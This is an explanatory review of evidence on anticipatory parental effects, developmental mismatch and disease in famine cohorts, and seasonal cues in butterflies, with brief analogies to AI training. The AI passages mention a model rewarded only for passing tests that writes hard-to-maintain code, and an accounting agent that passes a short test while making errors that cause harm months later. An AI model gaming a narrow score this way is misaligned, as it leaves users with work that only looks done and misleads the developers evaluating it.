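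*Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* reports an experiment in which Lind and colleagues directly controlled how well parents' temperature predicted their offspring's. They kept 30 populations of a nematode worm, *Caenorhabditis remanei*, for 30 generations, starting from worms adapted to 20°C. Some populations stayed at 20°C, some moved to a constant 25°C, and others warmed gradually from 20°C to 25°C. In all of these, the parents' temperature was a good guide to the offspring's. Other populations switched temperature every second generation, so offspring had an even chance of meeting the same temperature as their parents. A further set switched more slowly but did not go through the full test.

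The researchers then raised parents from each population at 20°C or 25°C and counted how many young their offspring produced at 25°C. Worms from the predictable regimes produced more young if their parents had also lived at 25°C. In the populations that had switched every second generation, the parents' temperature made no difference.

The populations kept at 20°C also showed the parental effect, although they had not experienced 25°C for at least 45 generations, so their ancestors probably already had it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the effect disappears in unpredictable environments than that it evolves in predictable ones.

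The experiment also has some weak points. The difference between regimes in total reproduction just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). A second measure of fitness, which gives more weight to early offspring, did differ significantly between regimes (p = 0.019), but not quite as theory predicts. On that measure, only the gradually warming populations benefited from a match, and the switching populations did best at 25°C when their parents had lived at 20°C. The experiment also had no group with warm parents and cool offspring, so it could not directly rule out that warm parents produce better offspring whatever temperature the offspring live at.

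### Weak effects elsewhere

Such cases seem to be exceptions. Across plants and animals, Uller and colleagues found that offspring benefited slightly when their environment matched their parents', but this benefit was small next to the direct effect of the offspring's own environment. Few of the experiments, however, included data on whether parents could have predicted that environment.

Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Transgenerational effects benefit offspring across diverse environments*, drew a more favourable conclusion from 139 experimental studies. But a benefit across diverse environments need not be evidence of forecasting, because a well-fed mother may produce stronger young that do better wherever they live. Biologists call this a condition-transfer effect, which is a silver-spoon effect passed from one generation to the next.

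Predators should provide some of the best evidence for forecasting, because the danger is obvious and specific defences work against it. *Predator-induced transgenerational plasticity in animals* (MacLeod, Monestier and colleagues, 2022) combined 441 measurements from 49 studies of 29 species and found that parents' exposure to predators clearly changed their offspring. The estimated effect was large, about one standard deviation, when direction was ignored, but the average was close to zero (0.02) when direction was included, because exposure raised some traits and lowered others.

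That average alone doesn't refute forecasting, since freezing may be the best defence against one predator and fleeing the best against another. A more direct test uses the 13 studies that measured offspring in dangerous or safe conditions, or in response to a predator. If parents prepare their young for danger, the effects should be more favourable where danger is present. They were more favourable in dangerous conditions (0.10) than in safe ones (−0.12), but the difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.18). Only five of the 49 studies measured survival itself, and parental exposure raised it in two and lowered it in three.

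In *Evolutionary shifts in condition-transfer effects but not anticipatory maternal effects*, Lee, Stoner and colleagues (2026) bred Trinidadian killifish from streams with many predators and from streams where killifish are the only fish. They raised mothers on plentiful or restricted food, then divided each mother's young between the same two diets. A forecast would give an advantage to young whose diet matched their mother's.

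The young fish's own diet affected their weight about fifteen times as much as their mother's diet did. Body condition, a measure of weight for length, also showed no sign of a benefit when the two diets matched. When both mother and young were underfed, the young were in slightly worse condition than the separate effects of the two diets would predict, which is the opposite of what forecasting implies.

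The mother's diet mattered most before hatching. Eggs from poorly fed mothers took about three days longer to develop, and the delay was greater in fish from the dangerous streams. Lee and colleagues interpret this as condition transfer, and suggest that it may be adaptive in its own right where fast development is valuable. The young fish only began to eat after hatching, so egg development couldn't have revealed a match between their diet and their mother's. The evidence against forecasting therefore rests on the young fish's weight and condition.

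### How early death can imitate a forecast

Even a clear matching benefit may have a cause other than forecasting. A harsh start kills some animals before adulthood, usually the weakest. Researchers who study only adults then compare the stronger survivors of a harsh start with a mix of strong and weak animals from a benign one.

Suppose that no animal in a population forecasts its adult environment, and that half the animals are robust and half are frail. In a benign adulthood, each would raise five offspring. In a harsh adulthood, robust animals would raise four each and frail animals one. A benign early life kills none of them, but a harsh one kills every frail animal and does lasting damage to the robust ones, so that each raises one fewer offspring.

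| Start in life | Offspring per adult, harsh adulthood | Offspring per adult, benign adulthood | Offspring per newborn, harsh adulthood | Offspring per newborn, benign adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Benign | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Among adults, those from a harsh start do better in harsh conditions and those from a benign start do better in benign ones, as forecasting predicts. The pattern disappears when every individual is counted from birth, because the benign start is then better in both conditions. Comparing each adult with itself in good and bad years would still give the false impression of forecasting, because adults from the harsh start lose one offspring when conditions turn harsh, while those from the benign start lose 2.5 on average.

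*Testing early life effects frameworks* (Rosenbaum, Malani and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible case of such forecasting in roe deer. Females born in poor conditions appeared to cope better with poor conditions as adults, but this could be because the weaker ones had died in a hard first year.

*The role of viability selection in shaping short‐ and long‐term consequences* (Jarayseh, Masoero and Bize, 2026) reports an experiment that tracked this filtering in Alpine swifts from hatching onwards. It used 45 pairs of matched nests at a Swiss colony, with 223 nestlings in all. The researchers swapped two hatchlings from one nest in each pair for one from the other, which made one brood larger, with more competition for food, and the other smaller. They followed the birds until 2019, up to sixteen years after the swap.

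Nestlings in the enlarged broods grew more slowly, and 11.9 per cent of them reappeared as adults, compared with 28.3 per cent from the reduced broods. In both groups, larger nestlings were more likely to survive to adulthood. As adults, birds from the two kinds of brood no longer differed in size. Among birds that went on to breed, those from enlarged broods produced 1.83 times as many hatchlings over their lives as those from reduced broods.

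Nestlings from enlarged broods produced, on average, roughly 0.77 times as many hatchlings as nestlings from reduced broods. Adults from enlarged broods were 0.42 times as common but produced 1.83 times as many hatchlings each. A researcher who studied these birds only as adults might therefore have concluded that hardship improved them.

Jarayseh and colleagues also looked for a matching effect. They rated each year by nestling survival across the colony and found no sign that birds from enlarged broods did relatively better in bad years. With only 42 breeding birds in the comparison, they could have missed a modest effect, though they were less likely to miss a strong one.

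### Fifty years of baboons

Rosenbaum and colleagues ran one of the largest tests in a wild social mammal, using records of 295 female baboons collected from 1974 to 2023 in the Amboseli region of southern Kenya. Annual rainfall there varies more than fourfold and determines how much food is available. Baboons have strict dominance hierarchies, and high-ranking females get first access to food. A daughter usually takes a rank close to her mother's, but some females rise or fall when a group splits or one family overthrows another.

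The researchers measured early conditions by the average rainfall in a female's first year and by her mother's rank around the time of her birth. They then looked at whether an adult female conceived in a given month, whether a pregnancy led to a live birth, and whether the infant survived to 70 weeks, the average age at weaning. The records covered more than 8,400 months in which a female could have conceived, about 1,250 pregnancies and about 930 live births.

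Write *e*₀ for the quality of the early environment, *e*₁ for that of the adult environment, Δ for the difference *e*₁ − *e*₀, and *y* for the adult outcome. Rosenbaum and colleagues define the two hypotheses by how *y* changes when one quantity changes and the other stays fixed:

- Developmental constraint: ∂*y*/∂*e*₀ > 0, so a better start leads to a better outcome.
- Adaptive response: ∂*y*/∂|Δ| < 0, so a larger change in either direction leads to a worse outcome.

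Some researchers say "adaptive response" rather than "forecast" because a mismatch can be harmful even if the organism never made a forecast. A young animal may adjust to its present surroundings because doing so helps it immediately, and then keep the same phenotype as an adult. If conditions happen to stay the same, it will do as well later as if it had predicted them. Researchers can't distinguish these two possibilities using only data on environments and adult outcomes.

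To estimate the two slopes, the researchers fitted a quadratic regression:

*y* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*e*₀ + *c*₂|Δ| + *c*₃*e*₀² + *c*₄|Δ|² + *c*₅*e*₀|Δ| + error.

The squared terms allow effects to level off or grow, as when extra rain helps a great deal in a drought but little in a wet year. The last term lets the effect of a change depend on the starting point. Differentiating gives one test for each hypothesis:

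- Constraint: *c*₁ + 2*c*₃*e*₀ + *c*₅|Δ| > 0.
- Adaptive response: *c*₂ + 2*c*₄|Δ| + *c*₅*e*₀ < 0.

In earlier simulations, the method had detected constraint every time it was present and adaptive responses 90 per cent of the time. The researchers tested for constraint by comparing females within the same social group, since each female has only one childhood. To test for adaptive responses, they could also compare the years in a female's life that resembled her early life with those that did not.

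Neither rainfall in a female's first year nor its difference from rainfall in adulthood had a detectable effect on conception, live birth or infant survival (the smallest of the six p-values was 0.451). Rank had no detectable effect on conception or live birth either.

Two results on infant survival were suggestive. Infants were less likely to survive if their mother had been born to a low-ranking female. Survival differed by about 10 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the grandmother's rank, against an average of 74 per cent, which fits constraint (p = 0.043). Infants were also less likely to survive if their mother's rank had changed more since her birth. This fits an adaptive response, but the estimated gap of about 44 percentage points was very uncertain (p = 0.081).

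Even if early life had no effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 almost half the time. Rosenbaum and colleagues therefore also calculated q-values, which adjust for the number of tests. These were 0.095 for early rank and 0.441 for the change in rank, so the evidence for the first effect is weak and there is hardly any for the second.

Both results also have other possible explanations. Since *e*₁ = *e*₀ + Δ, raising *e*₀ while Δ stays fixed also raises *e*₁. An apparent benefit of high rank at birth may therefore be a benefit of high rank in adulthood, and the two ranks had a correlation of 0.71 in the infant survival data. Changes in rank can also have causes that could themselves harm an infant, whatever phenotype its mother had developed. Females often rise when a group splits under food stress, and they may fall because they are ill or injured.

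A bad start can still harm baboons. Earlier work at Amboseli found that early adversity shortens females' lives, and lifespan accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the variation in how many offspring they leave, so constraint may act mainly through survival. An earlier analysis of 50 females found that those born in drought conceived less readily in later droughts, which is the opposite of what forecasting predicts. The new study, with more animals and a finer measure of rainfall, did not find that effect.

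The evidence supports external forecasting when the cue is direct and the forecast reaches a few days ahead. In long-lived animals it remains mostly a hypothesis, and Rosenbaum and colleagues say that few mammalian studies support the mismatch prediction. Human famine cohorts provide further evidence, but researchers can't assign people's early conditions.

### The same test for AI models

When a trained model does badly in deployment, we can likewise ask whether its training was poor or was good training for different conditions. Imagine a model that reads handwritten forms, which arrive as blurred photographs in harsh conditions and as clean scans in benign ones. A developer trains some copies on the photographs and others on the scans, then tests every copy on both. The table gives two invented sets of results, as percentages of entries read correctly.

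| Training conditions | Matching effect: harsh use | Matching effect: benign use | Better start only: harsh use | Better start only: benign use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Benign | 50 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Reading down a column of the table compares models that face the same task. When there is a matching effect, the best training depends on the use. Copies trained on photographs score 20 points higher than copies trained on scans when tested on photographs, and 20 points lower when tested on scans. When there is only a better start, copies trained on clean scans score 20 points higher on both.

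Comparing scores along a row is misleading. In the first example, the scan-trained model's score falls from 80 on scans to 50 on photographs. A model trained on photographs scores 70 on them, so different training could recover 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 reflect the difficulty of blurred photographs. A developer who had only the scan-trained model might blame the whole drop on mismatch.

If scan-trained copies scored higher in both columns but by different margins, there might be some matching effect as well as a better start, or the margins might differ only because scores bunch together near the top of the scale. It would be much stronger evidence of matching if scan-trained copies scored higher in one column and lower in the other.

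Biologists can rarely fill all four cells, one for each combination of early and adult conditions. The researchers studying swifts could assign nestlings to crowded nests but couldn't assign adults to bad years, and nobody can assign a baboon's rank. Developers can start every copy of a model from the same weights, train each on the same number of examples, and assign copies to all four cells at random. Poor training and training for the wrong conditions then produce different patterns of results across the cells.

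Selective loss can still bias the comparison. If training on blurred photographs often fails, and the developer tests only the copies that turned out well, those copies will make the training look better than it is, just as the surviving swifts made crowded nests look better than they were. The developer should count every training run, including the failures.

A matching effect wouldn't show that models forecast deployment, since training fits them to their data regardless of how they are later used. It is still useful to distinguish the two patterns, because they have different remedies. If there is a matching effect, developers should use training data that resemble the conditions of use. They should look for faults in the data or the training procedure if one kind of training is worse everywhere.

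## What does mismatch disease show about early conditions and later harm?

The thrifty phenotype is the best-known proposed case of mismatch disease in humans. A starving mother cannot supply enough glucose, the sugar in the blood, for all her fetus's organs. The hormone insulin makes muscle and fat take up glucose, but the brain, unlike muscle, can take it up with little help from insulin. A fetus that makes less insulin, and whose muscles respond to it weakly, therefore keeps more glucose for its brain and grows less elsewhere.

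*Consequences in Infants That Were Intrauterine Growth Restricted* explains that such adjustments may permanently change the body, because organs form during short critical periods. Insulin-producing cells multiply rapidly in the second and third trimesters, so a shortage then may leave a person with too few of these cells for life.

An adult with this metabolism may do well on a sparse diet, which demands little insulin. On a rich diet the same person gains fat, which makes the tissues respond to insulin even less. Eventually the pancreas cannot produce enough insulin, glucose builds up in the blood, and the person develops type 2 diabetes. High glucose damages blood vessels. Poor early conditions may also leave the kidneys with fewer filtering units, which tends to raise blood pressure. High glucose and high blood pressure both increase the risk of heart disease.

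Under the mismatch account, unlike one of plain damage, early food scarcity would do less harm, or even help, if food stayed scarce later in life.

### Birth weight in Hertfordshire

Hales and Barker based their hypothesis on men from the English county of Hertfordshire, where old ledgers recorded babies' weights. *Fetal origins of coronary heart disease* reports that diabetes and its precursor were three times as common among men who weighed 5.5 pounds (2.5 kg) at birth as among those who weighed 9.5 pounds (4.3 kg). Studies in Britain, the United States and Sweden replicated the association. *The Hertfordshire Cohort Study* describes a follow-up of 15,000 people born in the county between 1911 and 1930, which linked low weight at birth and at one year to death from cardiovascular disease by age 75.

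*Early Environmental Origins of Neurodegenerative Disease in Later Life* reports that Barker found a link between being born small and cardiovascular death, regardless of social class, smoking and obesity. This suggests that the link isn't just due to small babies often coming from poor families and living in poor conditions as adults. The risk was especially high when someone born small later became obese. Mismatch predicts this pattern, but so does the simpler idea that a poor start and obesity are both harmful.

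The early Hertfordshire studies also lacked detailed information about adult diet. Birth weight is an indirect measure of a fetus's food supply, since it also depends on genes and the placenta. Famines provide a better test because a person's date of birth shows whether the mother was starving during pregnancy.

### The Dutch famine

In September 1944 the German occupiers banned food transport to the western Netherlands, and an early winter then froze the canals. Official rations fell below 1,000 calories a day in November, then ranged from 400 to 800 for the next six months. By June 1945, a month after liberation, rations exceeded 2,000.

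*Cohort profile* (Bleker, de Rooij and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 2,414 people born at full term in one Amsterdam hospital between November 1943 and February 1947. The study compared the 821 who were exposed to the famine before birth with 764 born before the famine and 829 conceived after it.

At about age 50, some 700 of them took a glucose tolerance test, drinking a glucose solution and giving a blood sample two hours later. Average glucose was 6.1 to 6.3 millimoles per litre in those exposed to famine, depending on the stage of pregnancy, compared with 5.7 in those born before the famine and 5.9 in those conceived after it. All these averages are below 7.8, the upper limit of the normal range, so the famine caused a modest shift. Insulin was also higher in the exposed groups, which suggests that their tissues responded to it less.

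Coronary heart disease was more common only among people exposed to the famine early in gestation. It affected 8.8 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent of those born before the famine and 2.6 per cent of those conceived after it. But the group was small, so 8.8 per cent is only about six people, and the estimated odds ratio of about 3 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.1.

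Babies exposed to undernutrition late in pregnancy were 257 grams lighter than unexposed babies, while those exposed early were 79 grams heavier. Yet the early group had the most health problems later in life. Undernutrition can therefore do lasting harm without reducing birth weight.

Some of this harm looks like direct damage. Among people exposed in mid-pregnancy, when the airways branch rapidly, 24.8 per cent had obstructive airways disease, compared with 15.5 and 17.3 per cent in the two unexposed groups. It is hard to see this as preparation for scarcity, because poor lungs would be no advantage when food is short.

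Adult diet alone can't easily explain the differences, because people born a few months apart in the same city had much the same food available. But famine before birth may have changed what they chose to eat, so part of the harm may have come through adult diet. About 41 per cent of those exposed early in pregnancy got more than 39 per cent of their energy from fat, compared with about 25 per cent of unexposed people. Adult diet is unlikely to explain the higher glucose after exposure in mid or late pregnancy, since those groups were no heavier than people born before the famine and no more likely to eat such a fatty diet.

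All of these people grew up with plenty of food, so the study could not separate mismatch from damage. The test described in the previous section also requires people who were starved before birth and stayed short of food.

### The siege of Leningrad

Survivors of the siege of Leningrad come closer to fitting this description. German forces blockaded the city for 872 days from September 1941, and between 750,000 and a million people died. In the first winter most residents received about 300 calories a day, with almost no protein.

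Stanner, Bulmer and colleagues (1997), in *Does malnutrition in utero determine diabetes and coronary heart disease in adulthood?*, examined 169 people whose mothers were pregnant with them during that winter. The main comparison group was 192 people born in the city in the first half of 1941, whose mothers had eaten well during pregnancy but who lived through the siege as infants. A third group of 188 people was born in the same period outside the besieged area. All were in their early fifties.

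In the Leningrad Siege Study, starvation before birth made no detectable difference to glucose, insulin, blood pressure or heart disease when researchers compared the two groups from the city. Stanner and Yudkin (2001), in *Fetal programming and the Leningrad Siege Study*, compared these results with the Dutch ones and calculated that their study had 91 per cent of the Dutch study's statistical power, so its size alone is unlikely to explain the different results.

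| | Amsterdam | Leningrad |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the famine or siege | About 6 months | 872 days |
| Daily ration at the worst | 400–800 calories | About 300 calories |
| Food afterwards | Above 2,000 calories within weeks | Ration below 1,000 calories throughout 1942 |
| Two-hour glucose, starved before birth | 6.1–6.3 | 6.1 |
| Two-hour glucose, comparison groups | 5.7 (born before), 5.9 (conceived after) | 6.0 (starved only as infants), 5.7 (outside the siege) |

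*Early-Life Nutritional Programming of Type 2 Diabetes* gives mismatch as one possible reason for the different results in Dutch and Leningrad babies. In this explanation, both groups prepared for scarcity, but food became plentiful for the Dutch babies and stayed scarce for the Leningrad babies.

By their early fifties, however, the Leningrad women starved before birth had an average body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 26.9, almost the same as the Dutch average of 27.0. If a mismatch between the womb and adulthood were enough to cause diabetes, the Leningrad women should have been at risk too. The difference between the two groups is easier to explain if food in infancy and early childhood is what matters.

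The glucose figures also make it less certain that the two famines had different effects. People starved before birth in Leningrad had glucose 0.4 higher than those born outside the siege, which is close to the Dutch difference. The gap could be due to chance, and the outside group may not have been comparable because it came from an eye clinic and six workplaces. But if starvation in infancy also raises glucose, the main comparison would have hidden an effect of starvation before birth.

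The Leningrad study had other problems. Only 44 per cent of the people invited attended, and 132 of the 169 people starved before birth were women, in whom the effects of poor early growth may be weaker. Mothers in Leningrad had probably eaten poorly even before the siege, unlike Dutch mothers, and their wartime rations were almost entirely bread.

One Leningrad result does resemble a mismatch. Among women, blood pressure rose more steeply with body weight in those starved before birth than in those starved only as infants. A thrifty metabolism that harms mainly heavier people would produce this pattern. But Stanner and Yudkin report that the Dutch study did not find this pattern, and the Leningrad researchers tested many outcomes, so the result could be due to chance.

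*Maternal nutrition and its intergenerational links to non-communicable disease metabolic risk factors* reviewed eleven studies of famine during pregnancy. Seven, five Dutch and two Chinese, found worse blood pressure, blood fats or glucose in the offspring. The other four, one Dutch, two Chinese and the Leningrad study, did not. Since some studies of the Dutch and Chinese famines were also negative, the Leningrad result is weak evidence that continued scarcity protected anyone.

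### Catch-up growth and selective survival

Catch-up growth, in which an undersized baby grows unusually fast once food is available, may explain the contrast between the Dutch and Leningrad findings without assuming that the fetus forecasts its later environment. In the Netherlands, food returned within weeks, so babies could catch up quickly. In Leningrad, babies exposed to the famine in early or mid-pregnancy faced at least six more months of malnutrition after birth.

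Stanner and Yudkin cite several studies that link rapid growth after a poor start to later disease. Among Finnish men, cardiovascular disease was most common in those who had been thin at birth but heavier at seven. Among children in Pune, India, those born small who became fatter in infancy had the highest glucose and insulin levels after a glucose drink. In rats whose mothers had eaten too little protein during pregnancy, catch-up growth was associated with higher blood pressure and a shorter life.

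These findings do not rule out a mistaken forecast as the cause of later harm. Plentiful food after a hungry pregnancy creates a mismatch and also allows rapid catch-up growth, so the two explanations often predict the same outcome. Their predictions differ for someone who grows slowly through a hungry childhood and has plenty of food only as an adult. A forecast fixed before birth would then be wrong, but there would be no early catch-up growth to cause harm. The Leningrad results fit better with catch-up growth, or with a forecast that infants can still revise.

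The contrast could also be due to selective survival, which can make a bad start look harmless. During the worst winter, the birth rate in Leningrad fell by about 75 per cent, while fertility in the Netherlands fell by about half, so selection was probably stronger in Leningrad. Stanner and Yudkin doubt that selective survival could hide harm from exposure late in pregnancy, but deaths after birth could still have removed some of the most affected babies.

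The only critical tests of forecasting in humans identified in *Developmental plasticity* (2018) came from pre-industrial Finland. People born there in poor conditions had lower fertility and survival when they faced hard conditions again as adults. This is evidence against forecasting and for lasting damage, although it concerns reproduction and survival rather than diabetes.

### Sugar rationing in Britain

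British rationing restricted sugar without causing starvation. The government calculated weekly food allowances to meet minimum nutritional needs while strictly limiting sugar and sweets (Zheng and colleagues, 2025, *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*). Adults ate about 41 grams of sugar a day in early 1953 and nearly twice as much soon after sugar rationing ended that September.

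Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024), in *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life*, used this change to compare adults in UK Biobank, a large health study of volunteers. The comparison included 38,155 people exposed to rationing and 22,028 not exposed, according to the Science Media Centre's roundup of expert comments, *expert reaction to study on sugar rationing in utero and early life*. Early exposure to rationing was associated with about a 35 per cent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and about a 20 per cent lower risk of high blood pressure. Among people who developed these diseases, diabetes began four years later and high blood pressure two years later in those exposed to rationing. Rationing before birth alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk.

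Early restriction followed by plenty was therefore associated with less disease. This result falls outside the thrifty phenotype account, because pregnant women on rations had enough to eat and their fetuses had no famine to prepare for. It looks more like a silver spoon effect. It would contradict a broader version of mismatch, in which any change from a sparse early diet to a richer adult one is harmful.

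How much of the benefit came from sugar is disputed. *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment* (Cirillo, 2026) criticises a later study of cancer, but its objections apply to any study with the same cut-off. Household sugar intake had already reached about 63 grams per person per day by the third quarter of 1953, compared with 72 grams afterwards. Babies' ration books included a sugar allowance, although it was at first meant for the mother. Fat consumption also rose by 12.6 per cent around the cut-off, and total energy intake rose by 100 to 150 calories a day. Cirillo accepts that the comparison can still estimate the long-term association between rationing as a whole and health.

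A shorter change in rationing gave a different result. Britain lifted the limits on sweets in April 1949 and restored them that August. *Prenatal sugar exposure shapes late-life human capital and health* (van den Berg, von Hinke and Wang, 2025) found that people who were in the womb during those months later had a body mass index about 0.09 lower and got slightly less of their energy from sugar. The researchers suggest that sweets before birth may have prepared people for a sugary adulthood, which would be a matching effect. They also suggest another explanation, that sweets may have made pregnant women happier. But the differences were tiny, and the study detected no effect on diabetes or cardiovascular disease.

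### Correcting a forecast in rats

If a fetus has developed for scarcity, treatment soon after birth might still change its later development. Researchers have tested this in rats with leptin, a hormone from fat cells that reduces appetite and indicates how much energy the body has stored.

In *Neonatal leptin treatment reverses developmental programming*, Vickers, Gluckman and colleagues (2005) underfed pregnant rats and injected some of their daughters with leptin daily from day 3 to day 13 after birth, at 2.5 micrograms per gram of body weight. The untreated daughters ate more, moved less and became obese on a high-fat diet. The treated daughters had normal food intake, activity, weight, body fat, glucose and insulin in adulthood. The same treatment had no detectable effect on the daughters of well-fed mothers.

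Sons responded differently. In *The effect of neonatal leptin treatment on postnatal weight gain*, Vickers, Gluckman and colleagues (2008) found that leptin gave the sons of underfed mothers some protection, especially on ordinary food, but made the sons of well-fed mothers gain more fat on a rich diet, even though they ate no more. In *Thrifty metabolic programming in rats is induced by both maternal undernutrition*, Ellis, Morris and colleagues (2014), members of the same group, re-examined the growth data and concluded that leptin had rescued only the daughters.

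Ellis and colleagues also measured gene activity in the livers of female rats, eight per group. In 949 genes, the effect of leptin depended on how well the mother had been fed. For 871 of these, leptin changed activity in opposite directions in the pups of underfed and well-fed mothers. Underfeeding during pregnancy and leptin treatment each produced a thrifty pattern on their own, but together they brought the liver closer to normal. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the natural surge of leptin after birth calibrates how much fat the body will maintain.

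These experiments show that at least some effects of underfeeding during pregnancy are reversible in rats, which is evidence against all of them being permanent damage. They don't show that the original change was a forecast of scarcity, because a treatment can also compensate for damage. The pups were still developing when they were treated, so we can infer little about whether adults could benefit. The treatment also helped some animals and harmed others, so anyone using it would need to know which animals had developed for scarcity.

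How leptin is given may also matter. *Oral Leptin Treatment in Suckling Rats Ameliorates Detrimental Effects in Hypothalamic Structure* cites earlier experiments in which small oral doses, given throughout suckling, protected the sons of well-fed mothers from obesity. The injections had made such animals fatter. These results vary too much with sex, dose and the mother's diet to support conclusions about human babies yet.

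### Two analogies with AI

Two points about disease and natural selection suggest what to look for in AI systems. They are analogies, not findings about models.

First, selection favours reproduction rather than health. Suppose that 60 of 100 underfed fetuses would normally survive to adulthood, but 70 would survive if they developed a thrifty metabolism. Each survivor has four children by the age of 45, and those with the thrifty metabolism develop diabetes at 60. The thrifty metabolism then results in 280 children instead of 240. Selection will favour it even though it makes people ill, because the diabetes develops after they have had their children.

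Training can likewise leave a harm in place if the score it rewards doesn't measure that harm. For example, a model rewarded only for code that passes a set of tests may write code that is hard to maintain, and more training on the same score may not help. The analogy is limited because developers who notice the problem can add maintainability to the score, whereas nobody can give natural selection a new objective.

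Second, some harm appears only after a long delay. Babies exposed to the Dutch famine early in pregnancy were slightly heavier than average. Between the ages of 18 and 50, 5.0 per cent of them died, compared with 5.3 per cent of people born before the famine and 3.6 per cent of those conceived after it. But by about age 63, exposed women were dying at nearly twice the rate of unexposed women. *Women exposed to famine in early gestation have increased mortality* extends this finding to age 76. A study that measured only birth weight and deaths before 50 would have missed this harm.

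An AI agent that keeps a company's accounts might similarly pass a one-day test while making small errors that cause serious trouble three months later. A model with fixed weights doesn't age, so the delay would instead come from errors building up in the accounts or conditions changing around the model. Developers can sometimes shorten the wait by running the agent through months of simulated records, but they will find only the kinds of delayed harm that the simulation can reproduce.

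## What happens to organisms and weather models when the climate changes?

A famine disrupts early life for a few years, but climate change alters conditions for generation after generation. It also affects AI models that learned to forecast from past weather. Animals that time their lives by the seasons are especially exposed because warming changes only some of the cues they use. For example, late summer is now warmer, but the days at the end of August are the same length as before.

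### A butterfly's third generation

The wall brown is a butterfly of European grasslands that normally has two generations of adults a year. The offspring of the second generation spend the winter as caterpillars in diapause, a dormancy in which development stops. Ittonen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Winters restrict a climate change–driven butterfly range expansion* that the caterpillars respond to day length and temperature during their second and third instars, the stages between moults. Short days trigger diapause, but a caterpillar that passes through these stages while days are long and warm may instead become an adult the same autumn.

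The adults of this third generation must mate and lay eggs, and their caterpillars must reach the stage that can survive winter before the cold arrives. If autumn is long enough, the population gains an extra round of reproduction, but otherwise the cold kills the young and their parents leave no descendants.

Van Dyck, Bonte and colleagues (2015), in *The lost generation hypothesis*, suggested that warming has made this gamble more common and more likely to fail. They wanted to explain the butterfly's steep decline in north-western Europe. *The genome sequence of the wall brown, Lasiommata megera (Linnaeus, 1767)* reports that its abundance in southern Britain has fallen by 87 per cent since the 1970s. In a split-brood field experiment, Van Dyck and colleagues divided each female's offspring between different places so that family differences wouldn't distort the comparison. All the caterpillars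 developed directly into a third generation where the species had recently died out, compared with 42.5 per cent where it still lived.

The difference matters because a mixed population has some protection against an early cold autumn. More than half the caterpillars would already be dormant in places where the butterfly survives, but none would be in places where it had died out, so a single bad autumn could destroy a whole population there.

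Van Dyck and colleagues call this a developmental trap. It is a case of evolutionary developmental mismatch, in which rapid change makes a familiar cue trigger the wrong developmental path. The trap occurs only if late-summer warmth speeds up the caterpillars' development by more than it lengthens the autumn, so that the cue shifts more than the conditions it predicts.

The field experiment was preliminary and doesn't establish that lost generations caused the local extinctions, since the places may have differed in other ways. A more direct test, *Larval development and diapause induction under climate change* (2025), kept young caterpillars from the Belgian coast, lowlands and uplands outdoors and warmed some of them by 0.5 to 3°C, depending on the month. The warmed caterpillars developed faster and became smaller adults, but they were no more likely to produce a third generation. Their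 region of origin made no difference either, although families varied a great deal. Fewer of the warmed caterpillars survived, so warming may be harming the butterfly in some way other than by triggering a third generation.

The Belgian experiment warmed only the caterpillars. In nature, a warm summer can also lead females to lay their eggs earlier, when the days are longer, and results from Sweden suggest that earlier laying matters more than the caterpillars' warmth. Ittonen and colleagues put eggs in outdoor cages around 20 August in two successive years. All 482 survivors entered diapause in 2021, and 671 of 678 did in 2022. In a 2020 pilot that began about two weeks earlier, only 72 of 242 entered diapause. The weather also differed between years, so the date may not explain the whole difference, but the lost generation hypothesis remains plausible for the earliest eggs.

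Warming has also helped the wall brown in some places. The butterfly has spread north in Sweden since about 2000, and its northern populations have evolved to enter diapause while days are still fairly long, which suits a region where winter comes early. Cold now limits the spread more than the timing of diapause does. At a site beyond the butterfly's present range, every caterpillar died in the second winter of the experiment, whichever population it came from.

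### When day length and temperature disagree

Day length reliably indicates the date. *Induction of diapause and seasonal morphs in butterflies and other insects* (Nylin, 2013) describes it as the main cue for insect diapause, often modified by temperature. But a caterpillar needs to prepare for the weather that follows a date, and warming changes what that weather is likely to be.

Abarca (2019), in *Herbivore seasonality responds to conflicting cues*, tested how conflicting cues affect the silver-spotted skipper, a North American butterfly that has two or three generations a year and overwinters as a pupa. Abarca raised caterpillars at average temperatures of 20, 26 or 32°C. Some had a constant 14 hours of light a day, as in midsummer, while others had days that shortened to 12 hours 50 minutes over seven weeks. They ate either kudzu, which is rich in nitrogen and water, or wisteria, a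 poorer food. Each of the twelve combinations had 40 caterpillars.

Day length was by far the strongest cue. Under shortening days, 155 of the 160 caterpillars that survived to pupate entered diapause. The five exceptions were all among the 28 survivors of the hottest treatment with the better food. They grew so fast that they passed through their first four instars while days still had more than 13.5 hours of light. The heat may therefore have sped them through the sensitive stages before the days became short enough to trigger diapause, rather than overriding the effect of short days. Abarca raises this possibility but cautions that five animals are too few to confirm it.

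Conversely, cold and poor food could induce diapause even with midsummer day lengths. Under constant long days, 74 of 75 pupae produced adults that season at 26°C, but at 20°C only 19 of 29 did on kudzu and 4 of 9 on wisteria.

Extreme temperatures did more damage than conflicting cues. Across all foods and day lengths, 147 of 160 caterpillars survived to pupation at 26°C, compared with 94 of 160 at 32°C and 73 of 160 at 20°C. An average of 32°C is rare in Maryland, where the experiment's conditions would apply, but it does occur in heatwaves. In these experiments, the clearest harm from heat to both the skipper and the wall brown was death rather than a wrong choice between dormancy and development.

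A species that times its development by temperature rather than by day length, which climate change doesn't alter, can shift too far instead of too little as the climate warms. Winter moth eggs must hatch when young oak leaves appear. In *Temperature has an overriding role compared to photoperiod*, van Dis, Salis and Visser (2024) exposed eggs to the temperatures of either a cold year or a warm year that averaged 1.36°C higher. The eggs in the warm treatment hatched about 20 days earlier. Shifting the seasonal cycle of day length by four weeks changed hatching dates by at most 2.5 days, and small accidental temperature differences could explain even that.

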